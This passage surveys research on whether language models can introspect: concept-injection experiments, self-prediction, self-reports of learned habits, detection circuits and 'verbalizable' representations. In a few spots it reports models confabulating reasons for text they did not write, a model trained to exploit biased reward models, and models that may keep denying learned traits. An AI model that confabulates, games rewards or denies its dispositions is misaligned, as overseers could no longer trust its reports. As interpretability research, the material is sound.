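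A model might also be right to disown a sentence that someone else wrote. Lindsey tested this with Claude Opus 4.1 by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asking whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. When he also injected a representation of "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently checks its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. In the Einstein experiment, the models could therefore have honestly replied that the reasoning contained an instruction they wouldn't have written, but they mostly invented reasons instead.

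### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested self-knowledge using predictions rather than explanations. They compared how well a model predicted its own behaviour with how well a different model, trained on records of that behaviour, predicted it. The first model did better, a result that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises as apparent privileged access.

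*Strangers to Themselves* and Moran and Whiting's comparison of 20 models found little or no such advantage. The three studies used different tasks. Moran and Whiting asked whether a model would succeed, which depends on facts about the world as well as on the model. A model can predict its own response to a prompt by partly computing it with the same weights that would produce it, which another model can't do. This is a form of privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to know its own strategy. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could predict that it would answer 95 and still be wrong about how it would reach that answer.

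### Describing habits learned from examples

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether models can report habits they learned in training. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit without naming it, then asked the models to describe themselves. A model trained to write insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure", although it had not been trained to describe its code.

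In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues found that this ability sometimes survives when fine-tuning can change only a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations whatever the input. This suggests a simple cause for some of these reports. Let h be the activations just before the output, b the bias vector and u_v the direction that raises the score of token v. The score becomes

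$$u_v \cdot (h + b) = u_v \cdot h + u_v \cdot b$$

The added term is the same in every context. If b raises the scores of words related to risk, the model will choose riskier options and will also tend to call itself a risk-taker. In a real network, b usually acts on an earlier layer and later layers transform its effect, but the idea is the same. The self-report is accurate, and it is grounded because it would change if b were removed. But b could produce the habit and the description separately, without the model having any internal representation of the habit.

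This explanation works best for habits that apply everywhere. In the symbol-arithmetic experiment, RL taught a model to reason forward on one kind of problem and backward on another. A constant push towards words about working backward couldn't enable the model to report which kind of problem it solves backward. Betley and colleagues' models learned from examples rather than rewards, so their result doesn't show that a model can describe a conditional strategy it learned through RL.

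### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's main experiment tests grounding by creating the internal state that the model has to report. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

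Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. When nothing was injected, the production models reported no injections in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At low strengths, the model usually noticed nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated its response. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

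Lindsey checked several simpler explanations:

- The vectors might make the model say "yes" to anything. They didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no".
- The model might claim a detection because it wanted an excuse to mention the concept. When the prompt invited it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
- The model might respond to any disturbance. Random vectors had to be much larger to have an effect, and even then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

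However, the results depend heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had recognised the concept. He also warns that the vivid details in the successful reports, such as a thought feeling "intense", may be invented.

Other researchers doubt that the reports come from inspecting the injected state. Morris and Plunkett describe causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces a true report by a path that doesn't go through that state. For example, a vector for "bread" can make a model output "bread" without the model inspecting its state. They consider detecting an injection stronger evidence than naming the injected concept, since "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that part of the behaviour in open models may come from the model detecting that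 the text looks improbable given its altered activations. Their models could often detect that something was wrong but made up what it was.

### The circuit, and when it appears in training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used 500 concepts to trace how Google's Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. Features that the paper calls gates make the model answer "no" by default when asked whether a concept was injected. An injected concept activates many other features, called evidence carriers, each of which responds to disturbances in a particular direction. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". A similar circuit makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions unless a familiar name suppresses the refusal.

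To test this, the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into a run with no injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on how often the model correctly named the concept when forced to guess, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and identifying the concept therefore rely on largely separate mechanisms.

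The paper also found that a push along a single "yes" direction can't fully explain detection. If it could, a vector and its exact opposite would never both trigger detection. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the researchers separately injected the difference between the two concept vectors and the opposite of that difference. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

Base models don't have this ability. Gemma's base model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. To find when the ability appears, the researchers tested the published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B and trained its SFT version further in several ways. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

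| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detections minus false alarms, in points | Detected and named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published SFT version | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Published DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| SFT version, more SFT on preferred responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT version, DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| SFT version, DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT version, DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |

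Only training that contrasted better responses with worse ones taught the model to distinguish concept injections from controls. The subject of the responses mattered little, since pairs from any single subject area gave some improvement. Much of the change came from fewer false alarms. The model still rarely named the injected concept correctly, and direct preference optimization (DPO) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) differed little on that measure.

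OLMo showed this ability after DPO and before its RL stage, so RL wasn't necessary for it. GRPO also contrasts better responses with worse ones, but the comparison doesn't include GRPO, so it's unclear whether answer-checking alone could produce the same change.

Gemma can detect more injected concepts than it reports by default. Removing the direction in its activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single bias vector on 400 concepts raised detection on 100 others by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. The vector is identical in every trial, so it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected. That information must already have been in the network, and the vector made the model more likely to report it.

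### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a reason why some internal states reach a model's reports and others don't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations h at position t affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

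$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The researchers combine this matrix with the one that turns final activations into token scores, which gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. They call activations built from a few of these directions the J-space. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model could say in general, rather than what it is about to say in one context.

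Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Its answer changed from soccer to rugby when they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one. They then split concept vectors, obtained by Lindsey's method, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part at the same strength. The outside part's effect disappeared when the researchers stopped it from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

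Some of this follows from the method, which selects directions because they lead to words. Naming a sport could also reflect a tendency to say "rugby" rather than recognition of a thought. The injected-thought version is harder to explain this way, because injecting the "lightning" direction while the model read the question made it name lightning when it reported what it had detected, but not earlier in its reply.

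In another experiment, the model read a passage set in the past and either continued it or said when the events took place. It continued the passage correctly in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the J-space only when it was asked about time. The model can evidently use a property of the text without representing it in a form it can report. If the same is true of the features for adding 36 and 59, that would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku could use them but not describe them. Intermediate results can enter the J-space, though. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space.

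The J-space can also contain traces of training. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" there in a model trained to please reward models with known biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. Researchers can read these words without relying on the model's account of itself. But they learn much less from a word than from a description of a strategy, and a model that has learned to deny something may still deny it when asked.
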